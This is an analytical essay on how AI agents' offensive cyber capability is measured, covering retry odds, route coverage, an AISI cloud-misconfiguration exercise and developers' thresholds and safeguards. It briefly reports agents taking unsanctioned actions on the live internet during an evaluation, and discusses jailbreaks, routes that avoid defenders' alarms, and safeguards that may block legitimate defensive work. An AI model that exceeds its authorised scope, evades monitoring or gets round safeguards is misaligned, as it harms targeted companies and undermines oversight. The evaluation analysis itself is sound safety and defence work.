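Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI result for GPT-5.5 of two successes in ten attempts, but a difference of one success in ten means little. AISI also publishes the average number of steps each model completed, which was 16 of 32 for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. That average measures how far a model got along one attack. Neither the average nor the success rate shows whether the model could have found another way to take over the network.

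OpenAI has two thresholds for dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* describes a High model as one that could help scale up cyber operations by automating them from end to end, or could automate the discovery and exploitation of significant vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

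- Without human intervention, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a high-level goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The condition about novel strategies tests goal success. The condition about unknown flaws requires breadth across systems, so a model with one working attack on each of many systems could meet it without finding a second route into any of them.

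In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models at High and said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, based on benchmarks and expert-led tests. In one test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Both results are completed attacks, and a second route to either would have added little to the case for the designation.

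Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no equivalent threshold. Version 3.4, in force since July, sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research and development. Anthropic addresses cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a new transparency law. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) also reports cyber evaluations separately from those under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

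### Why one success in ten is enough

A company would not hire a tester who succeeded one time in ten, but an attacker can run an agent again whenever it fails. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 90 per cent chance in 22. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning in December 2025 that models able to work alone for longer were paving the way for brute-force attacks.

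The calculation changes if failures raise alarms. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt ends in success, in a failure that the defenders notice, or in an unnoticed failure, after which the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so an attacker who never gives up succeeds with probability

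s / (s + (1 − s)d)

The table applies this formula to an agent that succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts.

| Chance that a failure alerts the defenders | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

On AISI's networks, d was zero because there were no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The models started with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once somebody had provided access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans new test networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would allow estimates of d as well as s.

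Even good detection protects only the company that has it. Suppose a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs uses the agent to attack 50, each with its own defenders and each with a 10 per cent chance of being breached. On average, five attacks will succeed, even if every failed attack raises an alarm, unless the companies warn each other quickly.

A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it appears. If an agent fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in four. A failure can soon go out of date, as happened with the two versions of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower.

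### When coverage matters for misuse

Coverage can reveal dangers that goal success on one network does not. An attacker who knows a second route can return after the company has closed the first. But an attacker with an AI agent doesn't need to know the second route in advance, because the agent can search again once the first fails. Suppose an agent on the seven-step network always reports ace and stops, so its route coverage is 20 per cent. If it would find bg whenever the company closed ace, that score greatly understates how persistent an intruder could be. Sequential blocking, in which the evaluator closes each route the agent finds and runs the agent again, measures this persistence more directly. For misuse, the evaluator should also record how long the agent takes to find each new route, since a company may be able to repair the next weakness before an intruder finds it.

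An attacker with several routes can also take the one the defenders watch least. Ordinary coverage does not measure this advantage, because a route that sets off every alarm counts the same as one that sets off none. An evaluator could put realistic sensors on the test network and separately count the routes an agent completes without raising an alarm. An agent that completes four routes but sets off alarms on all of them might then be less worrying than one that completes a single route without setting off any.

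The most serious misuse would probably involve many targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the risk from cyber offence in terms of large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model might enable by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. So the number of networks on which an agent can reach its goal by at least one route matters more than the number of routes it can find within one network.

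Coverage of route classes on a test network can indicate how many other companies an agent could break into, even when goal success does not. Suppose there are five types of weakness, each present in a fifth of companies independently of the others, and any one of them gives a capable agent a route to the company's data. Among 100 such companies, an agent that can exploit only one type will break into about 20, while an agent that can exploit all five will break into about 67. On a test network with all five weaknesses, both agents would reach the goal, but the first would cover 20 per cent of route classes and the second 100 per cent.

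A high count of whole routes would not necessarily predict the same thing. An agent could find hundreds of routes on one network by recombining a few steps and still fail on any network without those weaknesses. The most direct way to measure breadth is to test the agent on many networks and record its goal success on each.

High coverage can therefore add to concern about misuse, but low coverage should not reassure anyone if goal success is high. The agent may have stopped looking after its first success, as some of Incalmo's planners did, and one route is enough to steal the data. Low goal success is more reassuring, provided the testers tried hard to make the agent succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might let it do more.

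### Searching a real cloud system

For a defender, a long list of routes is useful only if most of them are real, someone can check them, and the company then fixes them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which these conditions mattered. AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of their research platform, which contained no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to gain more privileges, read other researchers' data or steal login details.

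The staff used three methods, each of which took more human work to set up than the one before.

| Method | What the staff did | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Asked a coding agent to review the platform's code for security flaws | The most reports of serious flaws, many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit |
| Autonomous attack | Told an agent to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read | A non-obvious flaw in how the platform isolated its users |
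| Supervised attack | Had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action | The same flaw |

The flaw in the platform's isolation led to an attack with five independent steps that let any ordinary user reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

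Tokens were probably a small part of the total cost, because experienced engineers had to check the reports. The source-code review was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. Some of the flaws it reported were deliberate design choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code, where the model had not checked. The models' severity ratings were also often too high. Staff sometimes used a second model to filter reports before an engineer checked the findings against the code and the live system.

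The autonomous agent could try its ideas on a live system, while the code reviewer only read code. That difference alone could explain why the agent's results were more reliable. The agent also had a definite objective and the reviewer did not, but these results don't establish that searching for one goal works better than searching for everything. AISI had no reference list of the routes through its platform, so nobody can say what share of them any method found.

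The exercise also doesn't show which model a defender should buy. AISI says that every model found something worth fixing and that different models suited different methods, but it publishes no scores for individual models.

### What checking and repair allow

The time needed to check reports can reverse a ranking based on coverage. For example, two hypothetical agents search a network with 100 real weaknesses, and the company's engineers can check 40 reports a month.

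| Agent | Reports | Real weaknesses among them | Real weaknesses confirmed in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Broad | 200 | 60 | 12 |
| Broad, with a filter | 74 | 54 | 29 |

The broad agent finds nearly twice as many real weaknesses as the selective one, but only 30 per cent of its reports are correct. If the engineers check them in random order, they confirm 12 real weaknesses in the first month and need five months to check every report. In the last row, a second model removes 120 of the 140 false reports and mistakenly removes six real ones. The broad agent is then almost as useful as the selective one after a month, and much more useful after two, when the engineers have confirmed all 54 remaining weaknesses. To predict how useful an agent will be to a particular company, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many reports that company can check.

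The defensive value of a report also depends on how many repairs the company can make. If it can make only two changes this month, a list of 30 confirmed routes is useful mainly for choosing those two well. Even a complete and accurate report doesn't improve security until the company acts on it. AISI's exercise improved its security because AISI repaired the flaws it found.

A wide search also makes it more important to keep an agent within its authorised scope. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation.

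### What one completed attack gives a defender

A completed attack proves impact. Each of the five steps on AISI's platform might have looked minor in a list of weaknesses, and an engineer might reasonably have put off repairing any of them. But an agent used all five to read data it had no permission to see, which proved that the combination was dangerous. Brenton acknowledged this benefit of completed attacks in the 2009 dispute.

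A completed attack also tests whether the defenders notice it. AISI's staging copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. One basic commercial system did not flag any of the agents' activity, so an attacker could have kept retrying unnoticed at a company that relied on it. A more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with sensors on the machines, correctly flagged some aggressive behaviour as unusual, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials and unexpected network traffic.

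These alarms may not have depended on whether the agent reached its goal. A tester should therefore record every alarm in every run, including failed runs, along with the step that caused it. The result applies only to the routes the agent tried. To test its alarms thoroughly, the company needs a list of routes (coverage) and an agent that can carry out each one (execution).

If the agent fails to reach the goal, the company learns much less. Ten failed runs do not prove to the company that it is safe, or to a government that the model is harmless.

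### Reading the two scores together

The table below shows how to interpret each combination of scores. Coverage here includes routes that an agent described correctly but did not complete, because otherwise low goal success would rule out high coverage.

| | High coverage | Low coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High goal success | For misuse, serious concern, with a greater risk that the attacker can continue after a repair. For defence, the most useful result, if the reports are precise. | For misuse, still serious concern. For defence, proof that one route works and a test of the alarms along it, but other routes may remain open. |
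| Low goal success | For misuse, concern if a person or another agent could carry out the routes. For defence, useful for planning repairs once somebody has checked the routes. | For misuse, some reassurance if the testers tried hard to make the agent succeed. For defence, little use, and no evidence that the network is secure. |

Whether a score is high depends on what it is used for. For misuse, a success rate of 10 per cent may already be high, because the attacker can retry. For defence, which routes the agent found matters more than how many, as the fix-set test showed.

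An agent with high coverage but low goal success is the easiest to misjudge. In the previous section's example, the surveyor noticed every route but often failed to complete them, while the executor noticed only one but usually completed it. If the surveyor passed its list to the executor, and the executor could follow any route on it equally well, the pair would perform like the all-rounder and complete 90 per cent of the routes on average. A developer who tested each agent alone would miss this. Tests for misuse should therefore include agents working together and agents working with a skilled person.

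### Whether the same list serves both sides

A critic might object that a coverage score is no more defensive than a goal-success score, because a list of routes into a company is equally useful to its owner and to a thief. By this argument, training agents to find more routes helps both attackers and defenders.

The objection is correct that attackers and defenders use the same list of routes, but they do not gain equally from each route added. The table applies two earlier calculations to the same lists of routes on the seven-step network. One is the attacker's chance of success if each step works 80 per cent of the time and failures go unnoticed, and the other is the fix-set test.

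| Routes in the list | Attacker's chance of reaching the database before any repair | Company's chance of closing all five routes |
|---|---|---|
| ace | 51% | 0% |
| ace, bg | 82% | 33% |
| ace, bdf, bg | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 91% | 100% |

Listing five routes instead of two adds about eight percentage points to the attacker's chance but 67 to the company's. The exact numbers depend on this small network. Later routes would be more useful to an attacker on a network where steps often failed. But because the defender has to close every route, the last few will often matter more to the defender than to an attacker.

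A stolen list's usefulness also depends on when it is stolen. Once the company has blocked a fix set for the list, none of the listed routes will work for a thief, even if the list was incomplete. Before the repairs, a thief can use the list immediately, while the company still has to check the reports, choose what to block and make the changes. If the company commissions a wide search and leaves the report unread, the list remains useful to anyone who steals it.

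Owners can usually start earlier than attackers, because they can search a new system before it goes live. They can also give the agent source code, administrator access and a copy of the network to attack. AISI's exercise had some of these advantages. An outsider normally has none of them, though an intruder who has stolen an employee's login might begin with the same access AISI gave its agents.

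These differences weaken the objection for a company that searches its own network and repairs it promptly, but less so for a developer that releases a model to everyone, including attackers whose targets are slow to make repairs. Developers mainly respond by controlling what a model will do and for whom. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic classifies cyber requests to its Fable 5 model to decide whether to allow, monitor or block them. Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because some allow only minor misbehaviour while others make a model much more dangerous.

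Such controls also have to withstand retries, because an attacker can reword a refused request. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, attackers adapt to the model's answers. To account for retries, OpenAI gives the model credit on that test only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of a set number of attempts.

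A request to find every route to a customer database may also look the same whether it comes from the database's owner or an intruder, so a filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell the two apart. OpenAI is instead restricting who can use Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and acknowledges they may sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work.
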